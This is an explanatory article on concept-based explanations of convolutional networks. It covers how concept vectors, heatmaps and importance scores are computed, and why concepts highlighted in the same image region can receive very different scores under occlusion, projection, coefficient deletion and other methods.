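# Why concepts found in the same image region can get different importance scores in explanations of convolutional networks

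## What are concept vectors, concept maps and importance scores?

A convolutional neural network (CNN) classifies images by passing them through a stack of layers, each of which slides small filters over the output of the layer below. Trained CNNs are accurate but hard to interpret, because everything they compute between the image and the prediction is a large array of unlabelled numbers. Researchers use concept-based explanation methods to find patterns in these numbers that match something a person would recognise, such as stripes, wheels or fur. For each pattern, these methods produce a heatmap of where it occurs in a given image and an importance score for how much it affects the prediction.

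Suppose a user asks why a network labelled a photograph "beagle". The explanation contains two concepts, which the user would call "floppy ears" and "brown fur" based on their example pictures. Both heatmaps highlight only the dog's head, but "floppy ears" has an importance score of 0.9 and "brown fur" has a score close to zero. This example is made up, but the situation is ordinary. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visual-TCAV* that two concepts with similar heatmaps in the same location can differ greatly in their importance to the prediction. Whether the gap reflects the network or only the method depends on how the software computes the heatmap and the score.

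### Cutting the network in two

An analyst first picks a layer and splits the network there into two functions. The feature extractor g takes an image x and returns the layer's activations, the numbers the layer produces for that image. The head h takes these activations and returns a logit for each class, a raw score that a final step converts into a probability. The whole network is f(x) = h(g(x)), and hₖ is the logit for class k.

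In a CNN, the activations form a grid. For a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, produces a grid of 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 numbers at each. Each number belongs to one channel, with one channel per filter, and the numbers at row i and column j make up the activation vector aᵢⱼ. Because the same filters run over the whole image, *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) treats each vector as a description of its own patch. The patches overlap heavily because earlier layers mix in information from the surroundings, so the vector over a dog's ear also carries some information about the rest of the head.

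*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) found individual channels that line up with human labels, but *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) showed that most concepts need several channels. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early CNN, combining about 16 of the 256 channels gave the best outlines of objects, while colours needed 128. A concept is therefore represented by a concept vector v, which is a list of weights, one per channel, or equivalently a direction in the space of activation vectors.

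### Concept vectors from labelled examples

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the best-known method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). An analyst interested in stripes collects photographs of striped things and random photographs, runs both sets through the feature extractor, and then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary in activation space and points to the striped side. For one class, 30 pictures per concept from an image search were enough to give a sensible result.

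These classifiers seldom separate the concept images from the random images cleanly. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, report that they typically reach 80 to 95% accuracy, and warn that a vector labelled "striped" may also encode something else. De Santis and colleagues skip the classifier and subtract the average activation of the random images from that of the concept images, because this was more consistent in earlier tests. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, also subtract averages, but they use cut-out image segments instead of whole photographs.

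Kim and colleagues flatten the grid into a single vector before they train the classifier, so the CAV has a separate weight for every channel at every position. On ResNet-50's last convolutional layer, that would be 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 weights. The heatmaps require comparing the CAV with the activation at each position, which has only one value per channel, so De Santis and colleagues average the CAV over positions to get one weight per channel.

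### Concept vectors without labels

Labelled examples limit the analyst to concepts somebody thought of in advance. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) removed that limit with a method called ACE. ACE takes 50 images of one class and cuts each into segments at three resolutions (15, 50 and 80 segments) to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It stretches each segment to the network's input size and passes it through the feature extractor. It then uses k-means to group segments with similar activations, and discards those far from the centre of their group. The remaining segments in each group serve as the examples for one concept, which TCAV scores. The groups look coherent to people. When 30 participants had to pick the odd one out of six segments, they were right 99% of the time with ACE's groups and 97% with hand-labelled concepts.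 Surprisingly, the most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Clustering may return several similar concepts, as Zhang and colleagues note.

Zhang and colleagues replaced clustering of segments with a matrix factorisation, in a method called ICE. They run images of a class through the feature extractor and stack all the activation vectors into one matrix A, with a row for every grid position of every image and a column for every channel. They then look for two much smaller matrices whose product comes close to it:

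A ≈ UW

Each row of W is a concept vector, and together these rows form the concept basis. Each row of U corresponds to one grid position and holds the amount of each concept there. With 100 images, ten concepts and the ResNet-50 layer described above, A is 4,900 by 2,048, U is 4,900 by 10 and W is 10 by 2,048. The activation vector at a single position is approximately u₁w₁ + u₂w₂ + … + u₁₀w₁₀. The explanation leaves out the residual, which is the part of the activations that the concept basis doesn't reconstruct.

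Many pairs U and W would do, and the choice depends on the constraints. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the common extraction methods all minimise the same squared error under different rules:

- K-means allows exactly one concept per row of U, so every activation counts as a copy of one cluster centre. Mixtures are impossible.
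- Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the concept vectors to be perpendicular to one another and picks the directions along which the data vary most. Its amounts can be negative. It can also miss a pattern that is present in every image, such as the dog's head in a set of dog photographs, because such a pattern adds little variation.
- Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) forbids negative numbers in both U and W. Concepts can then only add to each other, which suits layers that end in a ReLU, the common operation that sets negative values to zero.

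PCA reconstructs the activations most accurately, but people find its concepts harder to use. Zhang and colleagues showed participants an image with one concept highlighted and asked them to pick the matching explanation from five. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, participants were right 74% of the time with NMF, 66% with clustering and 38% with PCA, where guessing would give 20%. NMF's lead over PCA was statistically significant, but its lead over clustering was not. NMF has since become a common choice, for example in *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022).

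### From vector to heatmap

To draw a concept map, the software takes the inner product of the concept vector with the activation vector at each grid position:

M(i, j) = v · aᵢⱼ

The value of a concept map at each position is the sum of the channel activations there, each multiplied by the concept vector v's weight for that channel. A large value means the activation at that position points strongly along v. *Visual-TCAV* and *ConEx* both build their maps this way and set negative values to zero. Because v is used here to read a concept from the activations, *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) calls it a decoding direction. The paper distinguishes this from an encoding direction, along which activations move when the concept becomes more present.

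In ICE, the factorisation already gives a heatmap for each concept, since the concept's column of U can be laid back out on the grid. This heatmap differs slightly from the one computed with inner products, which uses v alone, because NMF fits all the amounts at a position together and the value for one concept therefore depends on which other concepts are in the basis. *CRAFT* averages activations over the grid before factorising, which leaves no amounts per position, so Fel and colleagues have to trace each concept's amount back to the pixels by other means.

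A map of 49 numbers then has to be enlarged to be shown as a picture. Bau and colleagues enlarge a channel's activation map by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the pixels between grid positions with weighted averages of the neighbouring values, and the same method works for concept maps. Each position on the ResNet-50 grid stands for a square of 32 by 32 pixels, so a dog's head 96 pixels across covers only about nine positions, and two maps can easily look alike at that resolution.

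If the software rescales each concept map separately to run from 0 to 1, a faint concept's peak will be as bright as a strong one's. De Santis and colleagues avoid this by setting the scale for each concept from its example images, and Elisha and colleagues do something similar with the average activation of the concept's examples.

Measuring overlap takes one more step, a threshold that turns each heatmap into a mask of highlighted pixels. The usual measure of agreement between two masks is intersection over union (IoU):

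IoU = (pixels in both masks) / (pixels in at least one mask)

The IoU runs from 0 for masks that don't overlap to 1 for identical masks. If two masks cover 4,000 pixels each and share 3,000, the union is 5,000 pixels and the IoU is 0.6. Bau and colleagues used the formula to compare a channel's mask with an outline drawn by people, but it also works for the maps of two concepts. The result depends on the threshold as well as the maps. Bau and colleagues keep only the top 0.5% of a channel's values across the whole dataset, Zhang and colleagues keep everything above half of the rescaled range, and Elisha and colleagues keep everything above the map's own average.

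### From vector to score

Nothing so far has involved the head of the network, and importance cannot be measured without it. TCAV's approach is to nudge the activations a tiny distance ε along the concept vector and see how fast the logit changes. For an image x with activations a = g(x), the directional derivative is

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [hₖ(a + εv) − hₖ(a)] / ε = ∇hₖ(a) · v

where ∇hₖ(a) is the gradient, the list of rates at which the logit responds to each activation. A positive S means that a little more of the concept would raise the logit for class k. The TCAV score is the share of images of class k for which S is positive. If 180 out of 200 zebra photographs have a positive derivative for "striped", the score is 0.9.

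Any set of images produces a vector, even if the images have nothing in common. To filter out meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues retrain the CAV, typically 500 times, against new random images, and discard the concept unless its scores differ consistently from 0.5. They discarded "dotted" in one layer this way, although it had a high score for zebras.

The TCAV score uses only the signs of the gradients, not their sizes. De Santis and colleagues give the example of a golf ball, for which "grass" and "dimples" could have identical TCAV scores even if one contributes far more to the prediction. They also tested this while evaluating their own method. They trained networks on photographs of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, varying the share of images that carried a printed letter for the class, and then tested the networks on images with the wrong letters. Accuracy fell as the share of lettered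 training images rose, so the networks relied on the letters to different degrees. Yet TCAV scores stayed high for both objects and letters in the networks trained on lettered images. A score that also used the size of the gradients followed the accuracy much better. Other methods change a concept by a larger amount, or remove it, and measure how the output changes.

The relation between map and score is easiest to see when the head is simple. After its last convolutional layer, ResNet-50 only averages the activation vectors over the grid and takes a weighted sum for each class. Write qₖ for the weights of class k, bₖ for a constant, and ūᵣ for the average amount of concept r over the grid. Putting the factorisation into the head gives

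hₖ ≈ ū₁(w₁ · qₖ) + ū₂(w₂ · qₖ) + … + bₖ

The amounts ū come from the image. The products w · qₖ come from the concept vector and the head, they are the same for every image, and Zhang and colleagues use them as the importance of each concept. (They are also TCAV's derivative in this case. Its sign never changes from image to image, so a TCAV score computed at this layer from a fixed vector can only be 0 or 1.)

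A concept map shows where a concept is active, and an importance score measures how much the output depends on that concept. Suppose floppy ears and brown fur are present in the same amounts at each position over the beagle's head, averaging 0.4 each. Their heatmaps are identical, but if w · qₖ is 5 for floppy ears and 0.1 for brown fur, the ears add 2 to the "beagle" logit and the fur adds only 0.04. Fel and colleagues make the same point in their 2023 paper with a St Bernard on a lawn, where a "grass" concept may be needed to describe the activations but contribute little to the prediction "St Bernard".

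## How is a concept's importance measured by perturbation?

Perturbation methods replace TCAV's infinitesimal change with a finite one, run the network again and measure how much the output changes. The five main methods are to cover pixels, step along the concept vector, project the vector out of the activations, set the concept's coefficient to zero in a factorisation of the activations, or zero the channels or weights linked to the concept. Each method holds something different fixed, which can determine whether two concepts in the same image region get different scores.

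### Covering the highlighted pixels

Input occlusion starts from the concept map. The analyst thresholds the map into a mask m, with 1 for each highlighted pixel and 0 elsewhere, and paints the highlighted pixels in a neutral colour c. The whole network then processes the new image:

occlusion score = fₖ(x) − fₖ((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ c)

Here fₖ is the logit for class k and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Masking removes everything inside the mask and leaves the other pixels unchanged, so covering the beagle's head to remove "floppy ears" also removes the fur, the eyes and the outline of the skull.

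In this formula, the concept vector affects the score only through the mask, so two concepts with identical masks must get identical scores, whatever the head does with either vector. If the masks overlap only partly, any difference in their scores comes from the pixels they don't share. For example, two masks of 4,000 pixels with 3,000 in common produce covered images that differ in only 2,000 pixels. If the analyst removes concepts one after another without restoring the earlier ones, the second of two concepts with the same mask has no effect because its pixels are already covered.

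Ghorbani and colleagues used occlusion to check TCAV's ranking of ACE's concepts. They looked for the smallest set of concepts whose removal makes the network misclassify an image ("smallest destroying concepts") and the smallest set that allows a correct prediction on its own ("smallest sufficient concepts"). On 1,000 ImageNet validation images from 100 classes, removing the top five concepts made the Inception-V3 CNN misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. ACE limits the overlap problem by assigning each image segment to a single concept, so two concepts can share pixels only where segments of different sizes overlap.

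Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, applied the same test using masks that covered the pixels above the 80th percentile of each concept map. They extracted concept vectors from Inception V3 with singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, ranked them by gradient times activation, and used clustering to split vectors that mixed several patterns. Covering the most important concept cut accuracy by at least 80% for nearly 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and covering the top five did so for 962.

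The masks that produce these large effects are themselves large. If the percentile applies within each image, one mask hides a fifth of the picture, and five masks hide anything from a fifth to all of it. A random mask of the same area would show how much of the effect comes merely from hiding that many pixels. Graziani and colleagues also worry that masked images look unlike the training images, so they added a second test inside the network.

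Covering a region is also a crude way to remove a concept from a photograph. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) compares Visual-TCAV importance before and after a concept is removed from the images. Larger drops in importance were only loosely associated with larger drops in the class probability (rank correlation 0.656, where 1 would mean identical order).

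### Taking a step along the concept vector

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, kept TCAV's concept vectors and replaced the derivative with a step of finite length. Their method, RCAV (robust concept activation vectors), computes

s(x) = pₖ(a + αv/‖v‖) − pₖ(a)

where pₖ is the probability of class k and α is the length of the step, 10 in their experiments. The components of the activations perpendicular to v stay fixed. The step is equally long for every image, whether or not the image contains the concept, and the concept map plays no part. RCAV therefore measures what adding more of the concept would do, which is a different quantity from what the concept already there contributes. For a whole class, the score S is the share of images for which s is zero or positive, minus 0.5.

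To test RCAV on a network whose true sensitivity they could measure, Pfau and colleagues trained Inception-v3 on lymph node slides after raising the contrast of the cancerous ones, which let the network use contrast as a shortcut. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3% and recorded how the prediction changed. In an early layer, RCAV identified which of two images was more sensitive to contrast 92% of the time, while TCAV's derivative did so 45% of the time, slightly below chance. In three deeper layers, TCAV reached about 70%, compared with 83 to 91% for RCAV. RCAV's accuracy stayed between 81% and 94% for step sizes from 0.1 to 100. It was only 64% on clothing images with artificial textures, apparently because most layers don't represent those textures along one consistent direction.

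Methods also differ in which direction they step. RCAV steps along the classifier's own vector, which is a decoding direction, whereas *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* follows later work in stepping along the encoding direction. To see why, suppose the activation a at one position is ts + rd, where s is the encoding direction, t is the amount of the concept, and d is an unrelated pattern present in amount r. A good decoding direction w is perpendicular to d, so that the unrelated pattern doesn't affect the reading w · a. But unless s and d are perpendicular, w points in a different direction from s, and a step along w changes the amount of d as well as the amount of the concept. The encoding direction can be estimated from data as the covariance between the activations and the readings, divided by the variance of the readings.

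With this approach, the analyst draws the map with one vector and computes the score with another, so two concepts can have matching maps without similar encoding directions.

### Removing the concept from the activations

Latent removal takes away what is there. The simplest version is projection. For a vector v of length 1, the analyst replaces the activation at every grid position with

a′ = a − (v · a)v

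and the score is hₖ(a) − hₖ(a′). Since v · a is the value of the concept map, the map is zero everywhere afterwards, and the part of each activation perpendicular to v is unchanged.

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) is an early example of using projection to make a network ignore a misleading cue. In one test, a network had learned to associate handwritten digits with colours. The network with the colour vector projected out increasingly outperformed the original as the researchers gave more of the test digits the wrong colour.

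The result depends on the quality of the vector. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends training it on images from a single class, so that it doesn't pick up other features that distinguish classes. The 2019 paper, however, notes that a vector trained on one class may not apply to others, and gives this as the reason its results varied so much.

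Projection also affects other concepts. If a second concept vector w isn't perpendicular to v, its reading falls by (v · a)(v · w). *PaCE* (2024), a paper on language models, gives the example of an activation that stands for "red apple", where projecting out "red" also removes part of "apple". It instead breaks the activation down over a large dictionary of concept directions and subtracts only the share that belongs to "red". If the directions are linearly dependent, however, the activation can be broken down in more than one way.

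*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) gives a stricter definition, which sets one concept's strength to zero and holds the strength of every other concept in the vocabulary fixed. This standard is attractive for overlapping concepts but becomes hard to meet when their vectors are similar. If strength is measured by inner products and two concept vectors of length 1 have cosine similarity r, the smallest change that removes one concept without changing the other's strength is 1/√(1 − r²) times as long as a plain projection. This ratio is 1.7 for a similarity of 0.8 and 7 for 0.99, and no such change exists when the vectors are identical.

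### Deleting a coefficient and rebuilding

If the concepts come from a factorisation A ≈ UW, the analyst can set one concept's amounts to zero and rebuild the activations from the rest:

deletion score = hₖ(UW) − hₖ(U₋ᵣW)

where U₋ᵣ is U with zeros in the column for concept r. The amounts of all other concepts stay fixed. The residual is missing from both terms, so the score describes how the head responds to the rebuilt activations and not to the real ones.

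Fel and colleagues derived this score by applying occlusion to concepts instead of pixels. For a linear head, such as ResNet-50's, it reduces to the concept's own term in the logit, ūᵣ(wᵣ · qₖ). They also used deletion to test other importance scores, by removing concepts in order of importance and plotting how quickly the output falls. They proved that for a linear head, ranking concepts by this deletion score gives the best possible curve, and that gradient times amount and several other scores give the same ranking. The proof doesn't extend to earlier layers, where the head is no longer linear, and in their ResNet-50 experiments the importance estimates were generally less faithful there. Sobol and Shapley scores also perturb the amounts, but they vary several concepts at once.

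Deletion can give a high score to a concept that does little except support the reconstruction. *FaCT* (2025) reports that, in a test on 50 ImageNet classes, the output dropped sharply when the researchers deleted a few concepts at early layers. They suspect that these concepts were average activation vectors, which every reconstruction needs. The sharp drop disappeared when they left those concepts out of the test.

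Coefficient deletion and projection sound alike, but they remove different amounts. Deletion takes away uᵣwᵣ. Projection along the same vector takes away

[uᵣ + Σ uⱼ(wⱼ · wᵣ)/‖wᵣ‖²] wᵣ

where the sum runs over all the other concepts j, plus whatever part of the residual lies along wᵣ. With NMF the sum can only add to the total, since it has no negative terms. It is largest where other concepts with similar vectors are present at the same position. Apart from the residual, projection therefore removes at least as much as deletion, and the excess is greatest for concepts that overlap in the image and resemble one another as vectors.

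### The two kinds of latent removal side by side

Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, used both kinds of removal on the same concepts. To explain why a network chooses one class over another, they measured each concept's effect on a margin, the logit of the target class minus the logit of a rival class. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and used NMF to extract ten concepts per class from the layer before the final weighted sum. They then gave each concept a signed score with integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from no concepts to their actual amounts. For a linear head, this score equals the effect of deleting the concept's coefficient.

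One example compares the beagle with the English foxhound, two breeds that the network often confuses. Among the ten beagle concepts, one that was important for "beagle" overall did little to distinguish the two breeds. Another had a strongly negative score, so it favoured the foxhound. A concept's importance therefore depends on the chosen output as well as on the procedure. Two concepts on a dog's head could score alike for "beagle" and very differently for "beagle and not foxhound".

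To check their contrastive ranking, Visser and colleagues deleted concepts in ranked order and measured how the margin changed. They used two deletion methods, rebuilding the activations from the remaining concepts and projecting the deleted vectors out of the original activations. They plotted the results of both methods for the beagle and foxhound pair. For 202 class pairs, they removed the top two concepts by projection only, and compared the effect with that of removing random concepts or those ranked highest by ordinary importance for the class. Removing the top contrastive concepts moved the margin further in the predicted direction than removing random ones. It also moved the margin further than removing the top concepts from the ordinary ranking, especially for concepts that favoured the rival class.

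Visser and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of removal agree on the order of the concepts and on the direction of their effects. They advise against relying on the size of the scores, because the NMF reconstruction loses information.

With a linear head and NMF, deletion and projection had to agree on the direction of a single concept's effect. Deletion changes the margin by ūᵣ times wᵣ · (q_beagle − q_foxhound), projection changes it by a different multiple of the same quantity, and neither multiple can be negative. Their agreement on the order of the concepts is more informative, since the different multiples could have changed that order, but the direct comparison covers only one class pair. The warning about size matters most when comparing two overlapping concepts, because the gap between their scores is a difference in size.

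### Zeroing channels or weights

Switching off parts of the network is the bluntest way to change it internally. In their second test, Graziani and colleagues zeroed the weights corresponding to the concept vector's largest components. For the first concept of "lionfish", they zeroed 204 of 2,048 weights. They describe the cut-off as the 80th percentile, which would give about 410, so the exact rule isn't clear. As a control, they zeroed weights at random.

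| | Intact network | First five concepts removed | Random weights zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training images | 0.920 | 0.785 | 0.89 |
| Accuracy on held-out images | 0.762 | 0.676 | 0.734 |

On held-out images, removing the concepts lowered accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, and zeroing random weights lowered it by 2.8. The concept vectors clearly pick out weights that matter more than average, but zeroing weights chosen without regard to concepts still does about a third as much damage. Occluding the top five concepts in the image severely reduced accuracy for nearly every class, but removing them through the weights left most predictions correct. One likely reason is that occlusion destroys everything in the region, whereas the remaining weights can still use other information from the same place.

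In *CE-FAM*, Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025) build both the concept map and the score from the same channels. They add a small network to the classifier and train it to imitate CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The network estimates how well an image fits a phrase such as "blue feather", and the gradient of this estimate gives each channel a weight. The concept map is the weighted sum of the channels. To compute the score, they take the channels that contribute most to the concept, for example the top 20, and replace the value of each in turn with the average over all channels. The score is the area under the curve of the fall in class probability, so it can be negative if the probability rises.

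In one case, a ResNet-50 labelled an indigo bunting, a blue bird, as a goldfinch. The channel score for "yellow" was strongly negative for the correct class. Occlusion agreed with that score, since the network identified the bird correctly when Kuroki and Yamasaki covered the yellow regions of the photograph. They acknowledge that no ground truth exists for contributions of this kind, so they could judge them only by example.

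A channel or weight usually contributes to several concepts, so zeroing it affects them all. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) shows this in a small network that compresses colours into four numbers and reserves one of them for red. Projecting out red had little effect on other colours, but zeroing the weights for the same number made the network worse at cyan as well as red.

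### How the choice of procedure affects overlapping concepts

The procedures differ in what two concepts must share to get equal scores. The middle three rows of the table apply when the head is linear and the output is the logit. The first two of these rows also require vectors of length 1.

| Procedure | Two concepts get equal scores if they have the same |
|---|---|
| Input occlusion | mask |
| Step along the vector | alignment with the class weights, v · qₖ |
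| Projection | average map value (negative values included) times v · qₖ |
| Coefficient deletion | average amount times w · qₖ |
| Zeroing channels or weights | selected channels or weights |

Suppose "floppy ears" and "brown fur" have identical masks over the beagle's head. Occlusion will give them equal importance scores, while projection may give them very different ones. Both results are valid, because occlusion measures how much the prediction depends on the region, while procedures such as projection measure how much it depends on a particular pattern in the activations there. If the network uses the ears and ignores the fur, occlusion will not reveal this difference.

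Coefficient deletion can also give different scores to concepts that projection scores alike. Suppose a factorisation returns two nearly identical vectors and splits one pattern between them unevenly, with an average amount of 0.7 for the first and 0.1 for the second. Their inner-product maps are nearly the same, and so are their scores under projection, which depends only on the vector and the activations. Coefficient deletion, however, gives the first concept seven times the score of the second. This gap comes from how the factorisation divided the pattern, since the head responds to both vectors in the same way.

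### Why the scores need a random baseline

A raw score is hard to interpret because almost any change to the activations moves the output a little. Pfau and colleagues found that even random vectors produce nonzero scores. They therefore compare each concept's score with the scores of meaningless vectors. To get these vectors, they shuffle the concept labels among the example images and retrain the classifier, up to 500 times, computing S for each resulting vector. The p-value is the share of shuffled vectors whose score is at least as far from zero as the concept's. Because they test several layers, they apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests.

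To see how often the test raises a false alarm, they chose pairs that ought to be unrelated, such as textures and the class "great white shark". They then combined the RCAV and TCAV scores with three different baselines. These are the shares of tests that came out significant for the shark, before correction:

| Baseline | RCAV score | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors from shuffled labels | 13% | 60% |
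| Random vectors | 40% | 80% |
| t-test, as in the original TCAV | 93% | 100% |

After correction, RCAV with shuffled labels had no false alarms, while TCAV with its t-test still had a false alarm rate of 100%. Most of the improvement comes from the shuffled-label baseline, since RCAV's score fails almost as badly as TCAV's when paired with the t-test. Pfau and colleagues explain that the scores of shuffled vectors don't follow a normal distribution, and that the t-test underestimates their spread. However, nobody knows for certain that the network ignores texture in sharks, so some of the "false" alarms may be real.

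No concept can pass the test at the last layer when the head is linear. Pfau and colleagues note that S is then always 0.5 or −0.5, just as the TCAV score is always 0 or 1. The shuffled vectors therefore score as far from zero as the real one, and the p-value is 1. Many methods extract their concepts at this layer, where the analyst has to compare the sizes of the individual effects s(x) instead.

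Random directions make a weaker baseline than shuffled labels because activation spaces have so many dimensions. On average, a random unit vector in d dimensions captures only 1/d of the squared length of any given vector. With the 2,048 channels of ResNet-50's last layer, that is about 0.05%, so projecting out a random direction removes almost nothing. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) measures how well activations in language models separate texts with a concept from texts without it. Across 472 combinations of concept and model, projecting out the concept vector removed 66% of this separation on average, more than 2,500 times the typical effect of a random direction. The paper warns that such a baseline reflects the number of dimensions and not the structure of concepts.

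A fairer control makes a change of the same size in the same place. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) designs one for whole blocks of image classifiers. It replaces a block's output with its average, which is equivalent to adding a vector at each position. The control adds the same vector with its channels shuffled, so the change has the same length but no longer matches what the block computed. In the smallest MambaVision model, the real and shuffled changes reduced accuracy by almost the same amount, with a difference of less than 0.05 percentage points averaged over blocks. In DeiT-Small, which is built on attention instead of convolutions, the real change reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled one. Without the control, the accuracy drops in both models would have looked like evidence about what the blocks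 contribute.

This control is not limited to blocks. To project out a concept, an analyst subtracts (v · a)v at each position, and could also subtract the same vector with its channels shuffled. If two concepts have the same map, the real and shuffled changes for both have the same length at each position. If subtracting the "floppy ears" vector then does far more damage than subtracting its shuffled version, while subtracting the "brown fur" vector does no more than subtracting its own, the gap between the two concepts comes from the directions of their vectors.

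## Why can two concepts in the same place get different scores?

For a linear head, the answer takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose that only average pooling and a weighted sum follow the chosen layer, as in ResNet-50. If ā is the average of the activation vectors over the grid, the logit is q · ā + b, where q holds the weights of the class and b is a constant. Projecting out a concept vector v of length 1 takes (v · ā)v away from the average activation, so the logit falls by

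removal score = (q · v) × (v · ā)

The factor v · ā is the average value of the concept map, including negative values. The factor q · v measures how well the concept vector aligns with the class weights. The map doesn't depend on q, so it doesn't show this alignment. If two concepts have identical maps, the ratio of their scores therefore equals the ratio of their q · v values, which can be any number, including zero or a negative number.

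### A worked example

Suppose a layer has two channels and a 4 by 4 grid. The activation is (2, 2) at the four positions over a beagle's head and (0, 0) at the other twelve, so the average activation is (0.5, 0.5). The weights for "beagle" are q = (3, 0.1) and the bias b is zero, which gives a logit of 1.55. The concept vectors are (1, 0) for "floppy ears", (0, 1) for "brown fur", and (1, 1)/√2, halfway between them, for "dog's head".

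| Change | Map value on the head | Average map value | Alignment with q | Fall in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove "floppy ears" | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Remove "brown fur" | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Remove "dog's head" | 2.83 | 0.71 | 2.19 | 1.55 |
| Cover the head in the image | | | | 1.55 |

"Floppy ears" and "brown fur" have the same map, but the score for "floppy ears" is 30 times as high. "Dog's head" also has the same map once the software rescales it to run from 0 to 1. Removing "dog's head" removes all the activation in the region, because the activation vector there, (2, 2), points exactly along that concept's direction. Input occlusion gives all three concepts a score of 1.55, assuming that covering the pixels sets the activations there to zero. TCAV gives all three a score of 1, because their alignments with q are all positive. If the fur's weight were −1 instead of 0.1,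 "brown fur" would score −0.5 with no change in its map.

The three removal scores add up to 3.1, twice the logit, because "dog's head" shares its content with the other two. Removal scores are guaranteed to add up to the logit (leaving out b) only if the vectors are perpendicular and together account for all the activations.

### What one image leaves open

However, the gap between the two scores in the example depends on the head's weights along a direction that this image's activations don't contain. If two vectors v and v′ have identical maps, their difference v − v′ must be perpendicular to every activation vector in the image. Here the difference is (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the activation vector (2, 2). The gap is q · (v − v′) times the average map value, or 2.9 × 0.5 = 1.45.

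In ResNet-50's last convolutional layer, the 49 activation vectors of a 7 by 7 grid span at most 49 of the 2,048 dimensions. Two concept vectors can differ in the remaining dimensions, of which there are at least 1,999, as much as their lengths allow without changing either concept's map for that image.

The gap can still reflect a real difference that the network learned. Other photographs may show floppy ears on a white dog, or brown fur on a dog with pointed ears. The two maps differ on those images, and the network could learn from them that ears matter more than fur. But if the two maps were identical on every image throughout training, the layer would never have varied along v − v′. The training updates to q are combinations of average activations, so they would never have changed q along that direction either, and a gap in scores would only reflect q's random initial values. A gap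 in scores is therefore much stronger evidence of a real difference when the maps differ on some images.

In practice, the maps people see are rarely identical in this strict sense. If the software rescales each map separately, a concept with a map value of 0.2 over the dog's head can look the same as one with a value of 2, but its score will be ten times smaller even if both concepts' vectors align equally well with q.

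### Reading a concept and changing it

The calculation so far uses the same vector to measure how much of the concept is present and to specify what to remove. Two different vectors are needed whenever something else in the activations varies together with the concept's direction.

In the model from the previous section, the activation is a = ts + rd, where s is the encoding direction, t is the amount of the concept, and d is an unrelated pattern, or distractor, present in amount r. Let s = (1, 0), d = (1, 1) and q = (1, 1). The decoding direction w = (1, −1) is perpendicular to d, so w · a = t for any r. Reading with s instead gives s · a = t + r, which mixes in the distractor, so w is the better vector for drawing a map.

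The vector w is useless for changing the concept. Adding w to the activation changes the output by q · w = 0, while adding s changes it by q · s = 1, even though both vectors belong to the same concept. An analyst who moved the activation along w would conclude that the concept has no effect, although the output rises by 1 for every unit of the concept.

The maps of w and s coincide when r is close to zero, because both then show t. They also coincide if r is the same at every position and the software rescales each map to start at zero. An explanation that listed the two vectors as separate concepts would then highlight the same region twice, with scores of 0 and 1, even though both vectors reflect a single concept.

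Removal has the same problem. Suppose t = 2 and r = 1 at some position, so the activation is (3, 1) and the position contributes 4 to the output before dividing by the number of positions. The concept contributes 2 of this and the distractor contributes the other 2.

| Removal | Activation afterwards | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|
| Project out w | (2, 2) | 0 |
| Project out s | (0, 1) | 3 |
| Read the amount with w, subtract it along s | (1, 1) | 2 |

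Only the last row gives the correct answer. Projecting out s removes too much, because s · a is 3, not 2. Projecting out w sets the concept map to zero but leaves the concept in the activation, because each remaining channel equals t/2 + r, which still rises with t.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) gives the general relation between a concept's encoding direction, which it calls the "pattern", and its decoding direction, the "filter". The pattern gives the best linear estimate of an activation when the amount of the concept is known. The filter estimates that amount from the activation. Multiplying the pattern by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix gives the filter, which is turned away from directions that vary for other reasons. The two are only guaranteed to coincide if the activations vary equally in all directions. Projecting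 out the pattern removes all the linear information about the concept, while projecting out the filter disables one detector but another linear readout can still recover the concept.

### How far classifier-based vectors stray

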